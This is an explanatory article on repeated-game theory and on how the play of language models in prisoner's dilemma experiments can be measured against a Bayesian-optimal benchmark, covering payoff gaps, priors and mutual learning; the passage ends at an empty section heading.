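# Does Scaling Language Models Bring Their Play in Repeated Games Closer to Bayesian-Optimal?

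## What are repeated games, and what does scaling a language model mean?

In a repeated game, the same players play a single game, called the stage game, many times, and each player can see what the others did in earlier rounds. Repeated games are a standard model of ongoing dealings, such as two firms setting prices against each other or a shopkeeper serving a regular customer. In recent years, researchers have also had large language models play these games. A language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run on such models. One standard for judging their play is the Bayesian-optimal player, who holds beliefs about the opponent's strategy, updates them after every round and follows the plan with the highest expected long-run payoff. Whether larger and newer models come closer to that standard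 is an empirical question.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The most studied stage game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's points first and the column player's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

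If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns more points either way, and the same holds for the column player, so two players who each maximize their own points get 1 apiece when they could have had 3 by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

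Any four payoffs in the same order make a prisoner's dilemma. Robert Axelrod used the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 in his computer tournaments of the early 1980s, and many later experiments use them too. They also satisfy a second condition that theorists usually add, which is that two players who take turns exploiting each other must score less on average than two who steadily cooperate. With these values, taking turns averages 2.5 a round for each player, while steady cooperation gives each player 3.

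According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the prisoner's dilemma goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. So the first experiment was a repeated game, and the players did not always defect.

### What repetition changes

In a single round a player picks an action. In a repeated game a player needs a strategy, a rule that gives an action (or odds over actions) for every possible history of play. There are a lot of histories. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so after ten rounds there are already more than a million. The classic strategies get by with very short rules:

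- *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore the history altogether.
- *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the opponent did in the round before.
- *Grim trigger* cooperates until the opponent defects once, and from then on defects for good.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both punish defection. Over ten rounds, a player who always defects scores 50 points against an opponent who always cooperates. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, the same player scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14, while steady cooperation would have earned 30. The two strategies differ in whether they forgive. A player who defects in round one and cooperates afterward finishes with 29 points against tit-for-tat, one fewer than with steady cooperation, but only 5 against grim trigger.

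None of these strategies is best against every opponent. Always defect earns the most against always cooperate, which makes it the best response to that strategy, but it does terribly against grim trigger. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, the second against a field of sixty-three submitted by people who had all seen the results of the first. But two decades later it came fourteenth of fifty in the anniversary re-run closest to the original, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that success depends on who else is playing.

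### How long a future is enough?

Punishment only deters if there is likely to be a future to punish in. Let $\delta$ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger and nobody has defected yet. Cooperating from here on brings an expected total of

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

Defecting now brings 5 at once. After that the opponent defects forever, the best reply to which is to defect too, for 1 a round:

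$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiply both by $1-\delta$ and cooperation is at least as good when $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta$, or

$$\delta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5.$$

Delaying the defection doesn't help, because a player faces the same choice between the same payoffs in every round until someone defects. Two grim-trigger players are therefore in equilibrium, and cooperate throughout, whenever the game is at least as likely to continue as to stop. Cooperating earns 30 points against 14 for defecting at $\delta = 0.9$, but only 4 against about 5.3 at $\delta = 0.25$.

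Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used this payoff table for tournaments between language models and classic strategies. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, which gives continuation probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation at the first two, but at 0.25 the match is likely to end too soon.

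That threshold applies to grim trigger, and a milder punishment needs a higher $\delta$ to sustain cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, and earn 5 and 0 in turn. This is worth $5/(1-\delta^2)$, which is more than steady cooperation earns when $\delta$ is below two thirds. At $\delta = 0.6$, a player therefore does best to cooperate against grim trigger but to alternate against tit-for-tat, even though the two opponents play the same move in the first round.

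People may not cooperate even above the threshold where cooperation becomes possible. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments from 15 papers, with 2,415 human subjects. They found that cooperation is more common where an equilibrium can support it, but that high rates appear only where cooperating is still a good choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. The continuation probability also has a larger effect once people have had practice. For one set of payoffs (slightly more favorable to cooperation than 5, 3, 1 and 0), as the continuation probability goes from 0.105 to 0.895, their fitted estimates of first-round cooperation rise from 49% to 62% in people's first repeated game and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth. The models in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments carried nothing over from one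 match to the next, so they had no such practice, although their training text presumably contained plenty about the prisoner's dilemma.

### When the last round is known

Now suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. In round ten, there are no later rounds for defection to affect, so both defect. Both know in advance that this will happen whatever they do in round nine, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. By this argument, called backward induction, two rational players never cooperate.

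This argument rests on strong assumptions. Each player must be certain that the other will reason this way, and must stay certain even after watching the other cooperate for eight rounds. Without that certainty, the conclusion no longer follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a rational player thinks the opponent might be playing tit-for-tat, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until close to the end. In practice, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

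This matters when grading a player. Against an opponent playing tit-for-tat, the best plan for ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last, which scores 32 points. A supposedly rational player who defects in every round scores 14. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) ran ten-round games with OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 mostly defected, especially once its opponent had defected. They correctly point out that continual defection is the equilibrium policy in a game of known length, but whether it was also the best response depends on the opponent.

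### The folk theorem

With no known last round, the problem is that there are too many equilibria. By the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, which here means the continuation probability is close enough to 1, every combination of average payoffs that the stage game can produce and that gives each player more than 1 a round is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. A player can secure 1 a round by always defecting. The theorem got its name because game theorists passed it around for years before anyone published it. In the proof, everyone follows an agreed pattern, and anyone who departs from it faces defection forever, as in grim trigger.

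The agreed pattern can be unfair. Suppose one player defects every third round while the other always cooperates. The first averages about 3.7 and the second averages 2. A patient second player accepts this because mutual defection would give an average of only 1. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, at any continuation probability.

Almost any steady behaviour in a repeated game is part of some equilibrium, so checking whether a model played an equilibrium is a weak test. A more useful test is whether the model did well given what it could have believed about its opponent. The Bayesian-optimal player is the benchmark for this test.

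### Coordination games and public goods games

Two other kinds of game are common in the experiments. One is the coordination game, in which the players want to match each other's choices. In the usual example, which has the dated name "battle of the sexes", one partner prefers the football and the other the ballet, but both would rather go together than apart. Say that each gets 3 for meeting at their own favourite, 2 for meeting at the other's, and 0 for going separately. Going to the football together and going to the ballet together are both equilibria, and the stage game gives the players no way to choose between them. When the game is repeated, they can take turns and average 2.5 each, as people in experiments tend to do. A player who always chooses the football against a partner who alternates averages only 1.5.

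A public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Suppose four players start with 10 points each and can contribute any of them to a common pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 16 points, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. But each point contributed returns only 0.4 points to the player who contributed it, so a free rider among three full contributors ends with 22 points while the others get 12. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 and less than the number of players.

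### How a language model plays

The experimenter writes a prompt, a text that gives the rules, the payoffs and a record of the rounds so far, and asks for a move. The model generates a continuation, and a program reads the move from it, calculates the points, adds the round to the record and sends the longer prompt back. The model's weights (the numbers fixed during training) don't change during the game, so the model can adapt only by using the text in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

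Experimental setups vary in ways that can affect the results. Akata and colleagues labelled the options F and J so that words like "cooperate" would not influence the answer, turned off the randomness in sampling, and accepted a single token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave their models the chance of the match ending, told them to maximise their total score, and asked for a written rationale before the letter C or D.

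Once the prompt format and sampling settings are fixed, a model gives a probability for each move after every history, which is what a strategy does. The same model with a different prompt is therefore, strictly speaking, a different strategy. For example, when Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play an opponent who defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When they added to the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 was cooperating again by round three.

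### Three kinds of scaling

"Scaling" can mean at least three things for a language model. *Model size* is the number of parameters, or weights. *Generation* is how recent the release is, and newer releases usually come with new training data and methods. *Reasoning effort* is how much text the model generates before its final answer, which users can often adjust without changing models.

Published comparisons often confound model size with recency. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are successive releases, so when Akata and colleagues write that larger models generally did better, the improvement could equally be due to the models being newer. Payne and Alloui-Cros compared a "basic" tier (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with an "advanced" one (GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and describe the advanced models as both larger and more recent. If the advanced tier plays better, that design can't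 separate the effect of size from that of recency. Companies often don't disclose the parameter counts of their commercial models, so an outsider may not even know whether the newer model is larger. Comparisons between the two papers are also confounded by reasoning effort, since one set of models answered in a single token and the other wrote out reasons first.

Researchers can isolate the effect of size by comparing models that a developer released together as a family, with the same training recipe and published parameter counts. They can isolate the effect of reasoning effort by running a single model at several settings. The effect of model generation is harder to isolate because developers change so much between releases.

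### Skill and disposition

A model playing a partner who always cooperates might still be cooperating after nine rounds, earning 3 points a round when it could earn 5. Two different explanations would produce the same moves and the same score. The model may lack skill, the ability to pursue a goal, because it hasn't worked out that this partner never retaliates or what follows from that. Or the cause may be its disposition, a tendency to cooperate, retaliate, forgive or exploit. In that case the model could exploit the partner, but its play serves some other goal, such as a good result for both.

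An experimenter can try to separate the two by changing what the model is told. One option is to tell it what its partner will do. If it then starts defecting, it had lacked that information or failed to infer it. If it keeps cooperating, disposition becomes the likelier explanation, though the model may still be failing to act on what it was told. Akata and colleagues tried something close to this. They told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and GPT-4 defected in every round, which maximised its own points. GPT-4 could therefore exploit a cooperative partner, at least under that prompt. Another option is to state the goal, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did when they told their models to maximise total score. A model that then scores less than it could have is falling short of that goal, but this doesn't show whether it missed the better move or saw it and chose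 not to play it.

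## What would a Bayesian-optimal player do, and how can the shortfall be measured?

A model's shortfall can be measured by comparing its score with that of a Bayesian-optimal player, which starts out knowing as little about the opponent as the model does and makes the best possible use of every move it sees. The name comes from Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. This comparison is fairer than one with the best response to the opponent's actual strategy, because a player facing a stranger doesn't know that strategy.

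### Prior, posterior and plan

The Bayesian-optimal player starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using. After every round, the player shifts probability toward the strategies that made the opponent's latest move likely, and the result is the *posterior*. Let $P(s)$ be the prior probability of strategy $s$, $h_t$ the history after $t$ rounds, and $b_k$ the opponent's move in round $k$, which strategy $s$ makes with probability $s(b_k \mid h_{k-1})$. Then

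$$P(s\mid h_t)=\frac{P(s)\,\prod_{k=1}^{t}s(b_k\mid h_{k-1})}{\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\prod_{k=1}^{t}s'(b_k\mid h_{k-1})}.$$

The numerator is the prior probability of $s$ times the probability that $s$ would have produced all the moves so far. Dividing by the denominator makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a language model play the 5, 3, 1, 0 prisoner's dilemma against five opponents: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a player who cooperates at random half the time. Suppose a Bayesian player gives each opponent a prior of one fifth, and both sides cooperate in round one. That rules out always defect and halves the weight of the random player relative to the other three. The posterior is 2/7 for each of always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger,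 and 1/7 for the random player. After five rounds of mutual cooperation, the random player's probability falls to about 1%, and the other three are at about a third each. Those three remain equally likely until the Bayesian player defects, because they all respond to cooperation with cooperation.

A good plan therefore has to count what each move will reveal. Let $W(h)$ be the most the player can expect to earn from history $h$ onward, $u(a,b)$ the points for playing $a$ against $b$, $\delta$ the continuation probability, and $P(b\mid h)$ the chance of the opponent's move $b$ under the current posterior. Then

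$$W(h)=\max_a \sum_b P(b\mid h)\,\bigl[u(a,b)+\delta\,W(h,a,b)\bigr],$$

where $(h,a,b)$ is the history with one more round added. The last term covers how the opponent will react to the move and also how much the player will know by then. There is no separate bonus for curiosity. Information is worth exactly the extra points it lets the player earn later. A *myopic* player drops the last term and picks whatever pays most this round.

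Bayesian-optimal play is the plan that achieves $W$ for a given prior and goal. In the examples below, the goal is the player's own points. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) sets up language models' play in the same terms, but multiplies the total by one minus the discount factor to express it as an average per round. On that scale, a total of 30 points at $\delta = 0.9$ is 3 points a round.

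Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, trace the idea to John Harsanyi's work on Bayesian games in the 1960s and describe how AI researchers used it to control a program that interacts with others whose behaviour it doesn't know in advance. The program gets a list of possible behaviours, compares their predictions with what the others do, and plans against the most likely ones.

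How fast the posterior settles depends on the list of candidate strategies. A move or two can be enough to identify a strategy that never randomizes, but random strategies take far longer. *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) gave a Bayesian player a uniform prior over a grid of 121 strategies, which differ in how likely they are to cooperate after the other player cooperates and after it defects. The player's belief was closer to the true strategy after 500 rounds than after 50. Experiments with language models often run for only ten to thirty rounds, so against opponents like these, even an ideal player would often finish unsure which strategy it had faced.

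### Cooperating with a possible defector

Suppose the game continues after each round with probability 0.9, and the opponent plays grim trigger with probability $p$ and always defects otherwise. The opponent's first move reveals its strategy, whatever the player does. But the player makes its own first move at the same time, and if it defects, a grim-trigger opponent will defect in every later round.

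Only two plans are worth considering. One is to cooperate in round one and then adapt, which means cooperating for good if the opponent cooperated and defecting for good if it didn't. This earns 30 against grim trigger. Against always defect it earns nothing in round one and 1 a round after that, which is worth 9. The other plan is to defect throughout, for 14 against grim trigger and 10 against always defect. Cooperating first is at least as good when

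$$30p+9(1-p)\;\ge\;14p+10(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when } p\ge\tfrac{1}{17}.$$

So a player who is 90% sure of facing a defector should still open with cooperation, because cooperating loses only one point if the opponent is a defector, while defecting loses sixteen if it isn't.

The myopic player defects whatever $p$ is, because defection gives a higher payoff this round against either move. Better forecasts wouldn't help, since the player would defect and end up with 14 even if it knew for certain that the opponent was playing grim trigger. Kang argues more generally that an agent that only predicts the next move and responds to it shouldn't be expected to sustain cooperation that depends on later rounds.

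The threshold depends on the continuation probability $\delta$, and cooperation needs odds $p/(1-p)$ of at least $(1-\delta)/(4\delta-2)$. The required $p$ is 20% when $\delta = 0.75$ and 27% when $\delta = 0.7$, the value in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' prompt. As $\delta$ falls to 0.5, the required $p$ rises to 1, and below 0.5 no prior justifies cooperating. This is consistent with Dal Bó and Fréchette's finding that people cooperate at high rates only where cooperation is a good choice for someone unsure what the other player will do.

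### Testing a cooperative partner

Now suppose the opponent plays always cooperate with probability $q$ and tit-for-tat otherwise, still with $\delta = 0.9$. Steady cooperation earns 30 against either strategy but never reveals which one the player has met. To find out, the player can defect in round one, cooperate in round two, and see whether the opponent retaliates in round two, as only tit-for-tat would. Cooperating in round two limits the loss against tit-for-tat, which copies that move in round three, so the two can cooperate from then on. If the opponent doesn't retaliate, the player defects from round three onward.

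| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate throughout** | 30 | 30 |
| **Defect once, cooperate once, then adapt** | 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3 | 5 + 2.7 + 0.81 × 50 = 48.2 |
| **Defect twice, then adapt** | 27.8 | 50 |

The test loses 0.7 points if the partner is tit-for-tat and gains 18.2 if it isn't, so a selfish player should test if $q$ is above about 4% (0.7/18.9). With $q$ at 10%, testing raises the expected total from 30 to 31.2, so the test is worth 1.2 points. There's no reason to wait, since further rounds of mutual cooperation don't reveal whether the partner is tit-for-tat. When $q$ is above about 46%, it is slightly better to defect in round two as well and delay the peace offering until round three.

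If the alternative to always cooperate is grim trigger instead of tit-for-tat, a single test defection limits the player to at most 14 of a possible 30 points, and the player can't undo it. Testing is then worthwhile only if the probability of always cooperate is above 44%. With the same goal and updating rule, a player who puts 20% on always cooperate will therefore exploit it when the alternative is tit-for-tat but will cooperate throughout when the alternative is grim trigger. Steady cooperation doesn't prove goodwill, because a selfish Bayesian with a cautious prior also cooperates.

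David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch reported in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997) that exploring the opponent's behaviour could significantly improve a model-building player's results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998), they had the player keep a distribution over possible opponents and value each action by its long-run contribution, as the equation for $W$ does.

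Language models can find the exploitative plan, though not always promptly. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from 2025. In a game they show in full, the model played against a partner that always cooperates. It cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining twenty-three. The first seven rounds gave it good evidence that its partner was not playing randomly, but no evidence about whether the partner would retaliate if it defected.

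### Uncertainty when the last round is known

The backward-induction argument for defecting in games of known length also fails when the player is slightly uncertain about the opponent. For example, the opponent in a ten-round game might play tit-for-tat with probability $p$ and otherwise always defect. A player who cooperates until the last round, but switches to defection if the opponent defects first, earns 32 against tit-for-tat and 9 against constant defection. A player who always defects earns 14 and 10, respectively. Starting with cooperation therefore has the higher expected payoff when $p$ is above 1/19.

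That opponent follows a script. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved a harder result, in which the opponent is probably as rational and selfish as the player. The two players are called Row and Column. Column believes there is a small probability $q$ that Row can only play tit-for-tat, and that Row is otherwise rational. Both know how many rounds there will be. The argument goes roughly as follows.

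1. If Row ever makes a move that tit-for-tat wouldn't make, Column knows that Row is rational. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end.
2. As long as Column is unsure, she can secure a good expected payoff by cooperating until Row defects, because Row may really be the tit-for-tat player. The more rounds are left, the more this is worth.
3. A rational Row who imitates tit-for-tat earns almost as much as Column does, since tit-for-tat never falls more than one exploited round behind.
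4. By defecting first, Row gains once and loses all of that future cooperation. With enough rounds left, the loss is larger, so a rational Row plays exactly like tit-for-tat.
5. Each defection by Column costs her something too, so she can't afford many.

The number of rounds in which anyone defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on $q$ but not on the length of the game. With the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, the formula from Kreps and colleagues guarantees that Row imitates tit-for-tat while more than $6/q + 2$ rounds remain, which is 62 rounds for $q = 10\%$. They say that their bounds are loose and mention a case in which defection should occur only in the last round.

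During the cooperative stretch, Column's posterior stays at $q$ because a rational Row and a tit-for-tat Row make the same moves. A rational Row keeps cooperating because defecting would reveal that he is rational. Column may already know this, but if Row isn't sure that she knows, he keeps acting like a tit-for-tat player and she plays along, because cooperation benefits them both.

But the kind of doubt matters. If Column suspects that Row prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting her, while everyone knows that Column is selfish, the only equilibrium is defection throughout. If each suspects this of the other, long-run cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but equilibria without it remain. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely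 Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model on people in the laboratory and judged that it predicts behaviour well.

### The payoff gap

To measure the shortfall, the experimenter picks a few opponent strategies, sets the probability of each, draws one for every match, and has the model play many matches. The *payoff gap* is the Bayesian-optimal player's average payoff against that mix minus the model's average payoff. A gap of zero means that no player with the same information could have done better on average.

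Scripted opponents make this possible because their strategies are known exactly. They also put every model in the same situation. The supplementary notes to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) give this second reason, explaining that an opponent that adapts differently to each model would confound the comparison.

But the meaning of a small gap depends on the choice of opponents. Three simple strategies earn the following at $\delta = 0.9$ against even mixes of the opponents from the two examples.

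| | Grim trigger or always defect | Tit-for-tat or always cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 12 | 32 |
| **Always cooperate** | 15 | 30 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 19.5 | 30 |
| **Bayesian-optimal** | 19.5 | 38.9 |

Against the first mix, tit-for-tat earns the optimum without inferring anything, because copying the opponent's last move happens to match what a Bayesian player would do. Against the second mix, tit-for-tat earns 30, while defecting once and then adapting averages 38.75 and the two-defection version averages slightly more. Even always defecting, which also involves no inference, earns more than tit-for-tat against the second mix. A model trained on a lot of text about tit-for-tat could therefore look perfectly Bayesian in an experiment built on the first mix.

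A good score shows inference only if the opponents require it, so some of them should behave alike at first but call for different responses. Varying the share of each type makes it harder to score well with a memorized routine, which won't adjust to the change. For example, if the experimenter tells the model that 2% of its partners always cooperate and the rest play tit-for-tat, the model should never defect just to find out which type it faces. If 20% always cooperate, it should defect in round one to find out.

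Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model could play well without reliably identifying its opponent. At the end of its reasoning, the model identified the random opponent only 26% of the time, yet it put 87% probability on the optimal move. Defecting is optimal against a random player, and the model leaned toward defecting when unsure. Against tit-for-tat, where leaning toward defection is a mistake, it identified the opponent 51% of the time but put only 35% probability on the optimal move.

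The comparison has to cover the whole match. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) scores single decisions in a hide-and-seek game by *expected regret*, the best expected payoff available that round minus the expected payoff of the chosen action. This measure would be badly misleading for the prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting has zero regret in every round yet earns 14 points against grim trigger instead of 30. Counting how often a model makes the right long-run move can also mislead. Once a player has defected against grim trigger, defecting is the right move in every later round, so a player who always defects makes only one mistake in thirty rounds but loses more than half the available points.

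Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) measures its payoff gap against a best response that knows the other players' true types. A player with that knowledge would earn 20 and 40 for the two mixes above. The Bayesian-optimal player earns 0.5 and about 1.1 points less because it doesn't know the opponent in advance, so it makes little sense to count those differences as a model's mistakes.

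Ending matches at random makes scores noisy. At $\delta = 0.9$, a match lasts ten rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about nine and a half. Two steady cooperators then score 30 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 28, and after a hundred matches the standard error of that average is still nearly 3 points. It's better to tell the model the continuation probability, play a fixed but unannounced number of rounds, and weight the points in round $k$ by $\delta^{k-1}$. This gives the same expected total, except for the small part that would come after the last round played, and removes the noise from varying match length.

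### Beliefs, planning and goals

A payoff gap measures how many points a model lost but not why. The model may have wrong beliefs about its opponent, it may have reasonable beliefs but plan badly, or it may be pursuing something other than its own points. The first two are failures of skill, while the third is a matter of disposition and, strictly speaking, not an error.

One way to separate beliefs from the rest is to work out what a perfect planner would earn with the model's beliefs. Write $V^*$ for the Bayesian optimum, $V_m$ for the model's earnings and $V_b$ for the earnings of that planner. Then

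$$V^*-V_m=(V^*-V_b)+(V_b-V_m).$$

The first bracket is the loss from wrong beliefs, and the second is the loss from how the model acted on its beliefs. The second can be negative, as when a flaw in how the model chooses actions happens to offset an error in its beliefs. The split also requires estimating the model's beliefs, either by asking the model or by reading them from its internal activity.

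Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) made this kind of comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* They decoded beliefs from the models' internal activity and found that acting optimally on those beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. In their repeated games, each opponent picked its moves with fixed odds, so the model's moves could not change the opponent's later play. Missing the best action in these games is therefore a simpler failure to act on what the model had apparently registered, not a failure to foresee retaliation.

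The experimenter can also give the model the correct belief and see whether it plays better. Xie and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in hide-and-seek. On the same 54 decisions, the model picked the best action 66.7% of the time when it used its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and 96.3% when it was given the true value. Most of the shortfall on those decisions therefore came from inaccurate beliefs. But the sample is small, and hide-and-seek requires little planning once the player knows what the opponent is likely to choose.

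Distinguishing a bad plan from a different goal takes more information. Suppose a model plays against an even mix of tit-for-tat and always-cooperate opponents, cooperates throughout, and therefore scores 8.9 points below the Bayesian optimum. In the ideal case, two pieces of information should distinguish the two explanations.

| Why it cooperates | Told that the odds are even | Told that this partner always cooperates |
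|---|---|---|
| **Belief:** it thinks always cooperate is very unlikely | Starts testing | Defects |
| **Planning:** it doesn't see that a test would pay | Keeps cooperating | Defects |
| **Goal:** it cares about the partner's points as well | Keeps cooperating | Keeps cooperating |

A model that keeps cooperating in both cases might still be failing to use the information it was given, so it is sensible to also ask it to calculate the payoff of each plan. If it calculates that defecting earns 5 per round and cooperating earns 3, but cooperates anyway, a different goal is the more likely explanation.

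A player with a different goal can be just as Bayesian. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bayesian Reciprocator, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule but values other players' payoffs as well as its own. The weight it gives their payoffs depends on how confident it is that they share its goal. With the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, a player who gives a partner's points a weight of $w$ values a round of mutual cooperation at $3+3w$ and a round of exploiting a cooperator at 5, so exploitation is no longer better once $w$ reaches two thirds. Such a player has a large payoff gap against always cooperate if only its own points are counted, but no gap when judged by its own goal.

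### The choice of prior and goal

The main objection to this approach is that optimality depends on a prior and a goal, and the experimenter picks both. In the first example, always defecting is Bayesian-optimal if the player's prior on grim trigger is below 1/17. Never testing a cooperative partner is optimal if the player thinks grim trigger is likely enough. Someone who chooses the prior after seeing the play can justify many kinds of play, and it seems unfair to call a model irrational for not sharing a prior that nobody told it about.

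In simulations, Albrecht and colleagues found that priors can also have a significant effect on long-run payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the player plans. The wording of a prompt can shift a model's prior. Sobotka and colleagues told their models that players may adapt their strategies over time, which gave the models reason to trust recent rounds more than old ones. Doing so would lose points, because the opponents never changed. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' prompt, by contrast, mentions "a fixed opponent".

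The experimenter can answer this objection by fixing the prior and the goal in advance. If the experimenter draws opponents from a known mix and tells the model what it is, that mix is the correct prior. If the prompt says to maximize total points, that is the goal. A model that then falls short has failed at the task it was given, whatever prior or goal it might otherwise have used. The score is no longer open to the charge of arbitrariness, although the choice of task still is.

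A small gap against one mix of opponents doesn't imply a small gap against another, as tit-for-tat shows, so a fair assessment needs several mixes. Stating the odds and the goal also hides which odds and goal a model would otherwise act on, and people mostly use these systems without stating either. Running the same matches with and without the stated odds would help, since the difference shows how much payoff the model loses by relying on its own prior. Exact optima are available only for short lists of simple strategies. This excludes human opponents and other language models that are inferring their opponent's strategy at the same time, because nobody can write down how they play.

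## Do Bayesian players who face each other learn to predict each other?

Two Bayesian players who face each other learn to predict each other's moves if each starts out giving some probability, however small, to the way the other will actually play. This condition is harder to meet with a Bayesian opponent than with a scripted one, whose fixed strategy a player can include in its prior. A Bayesian opponent chooses its moves according to its current beliefs, which change every round because it is also learning.

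Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, gives a simple example of how this learning can fail. Two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. Each is certain that the other picks heads with some fixed probability, tries to learn that probability from past play, and plays the best response to its current estimate. But the best response shifts as the estimate shifts, so neither player actually picks heads with a fixed probability. Each gave zero prior probability to what the other is really doing, and updating cannot raise a probability from zero. Nachbar compares this to each player being sure that it is more sophisticated than the other.

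Simulating the opponent doesn't help either. If both players try it, each has to simulate the other simulating them, and neither ever finishes, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

### From a grain of truth to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, found a condition under which mutual learning works. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and plays a best response to its beliefs. It doesn't need to know the other player's payoffs, or even that the other player is rational. But its prior must contain a *grain of truth*, a positive probability on the strategy the opponent actually uses. (A slightly weaker condition is enough, which is that the player never gives zero probability to a course of play that could really happen.)

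The argument starts with forecasts. Suppose a player gives prior probability $w$ to the opponent's true strategy, and that strategy never randomizes. The player must then have given the opponent's whole sequence of moves a probability of at least $w$, since the true strategy alone contributes that much. The same number is also the product of the player's round-by-round forecasts. Every round in which the player gave the actual move less than a 50% chance cuts the product by more than half, so if there are $k$ such rounds,

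$$w<\left(\tfrac12\right)^k,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k<\log_2\frac1w.$$

A player who initially gives the truth a 1% probability can make at most 6 forecasts this bad, however long the game lasts. If the initial probability is one in a million, the limit is 19. A similar bound applies to opponents who randomize, except that the player learns the probabilities of their moves rather than the exact moves. In the long run, the player's forecasts of all future play come to match what will actually happen, which mathematicians call *merging*.

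If both players also best-respond to their beliefs, and those beliefs become nearly right about the moves that actually occur, each player does nearly as well as it could unless it is wrong about how its opponent would react to other moves. It may well be wrong about this, because it never sees the reaction to a move it never makes.

The result is therefore about the path of play, not the strategies behind it. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, completes the argument with a trick from earlier work, which replaces each player's reaction to moves the other never makes with whatever the other believes that reaction would be. This leaves the path unchanged and makes both players' beliefs about the altered strategies approximately correct, so the path is close to one that an approximate Nash equilibrium would produce. In such an equilibrium, no player could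 gain more than some small amount by changing strategy. Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must come to resemble an exact equilibrium. Levy (2015), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, took up that question, and Norman cites Levy as showing that play need not do so, at least under Kalai and Lehrer's own strong notion of convergence.

The theorem does not limit how many rounds the players need to learn to predict each other. The bound on bad forecasts limits their number but not their timing, and an opponent could cooperate for 500 rounds before doing something new. A player whose prior gives the opponent's true strategy a one-in-a-million probability could make 19 bad forecasts in a thirty-round experiment.

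### Why convergence doesn't select cooperation

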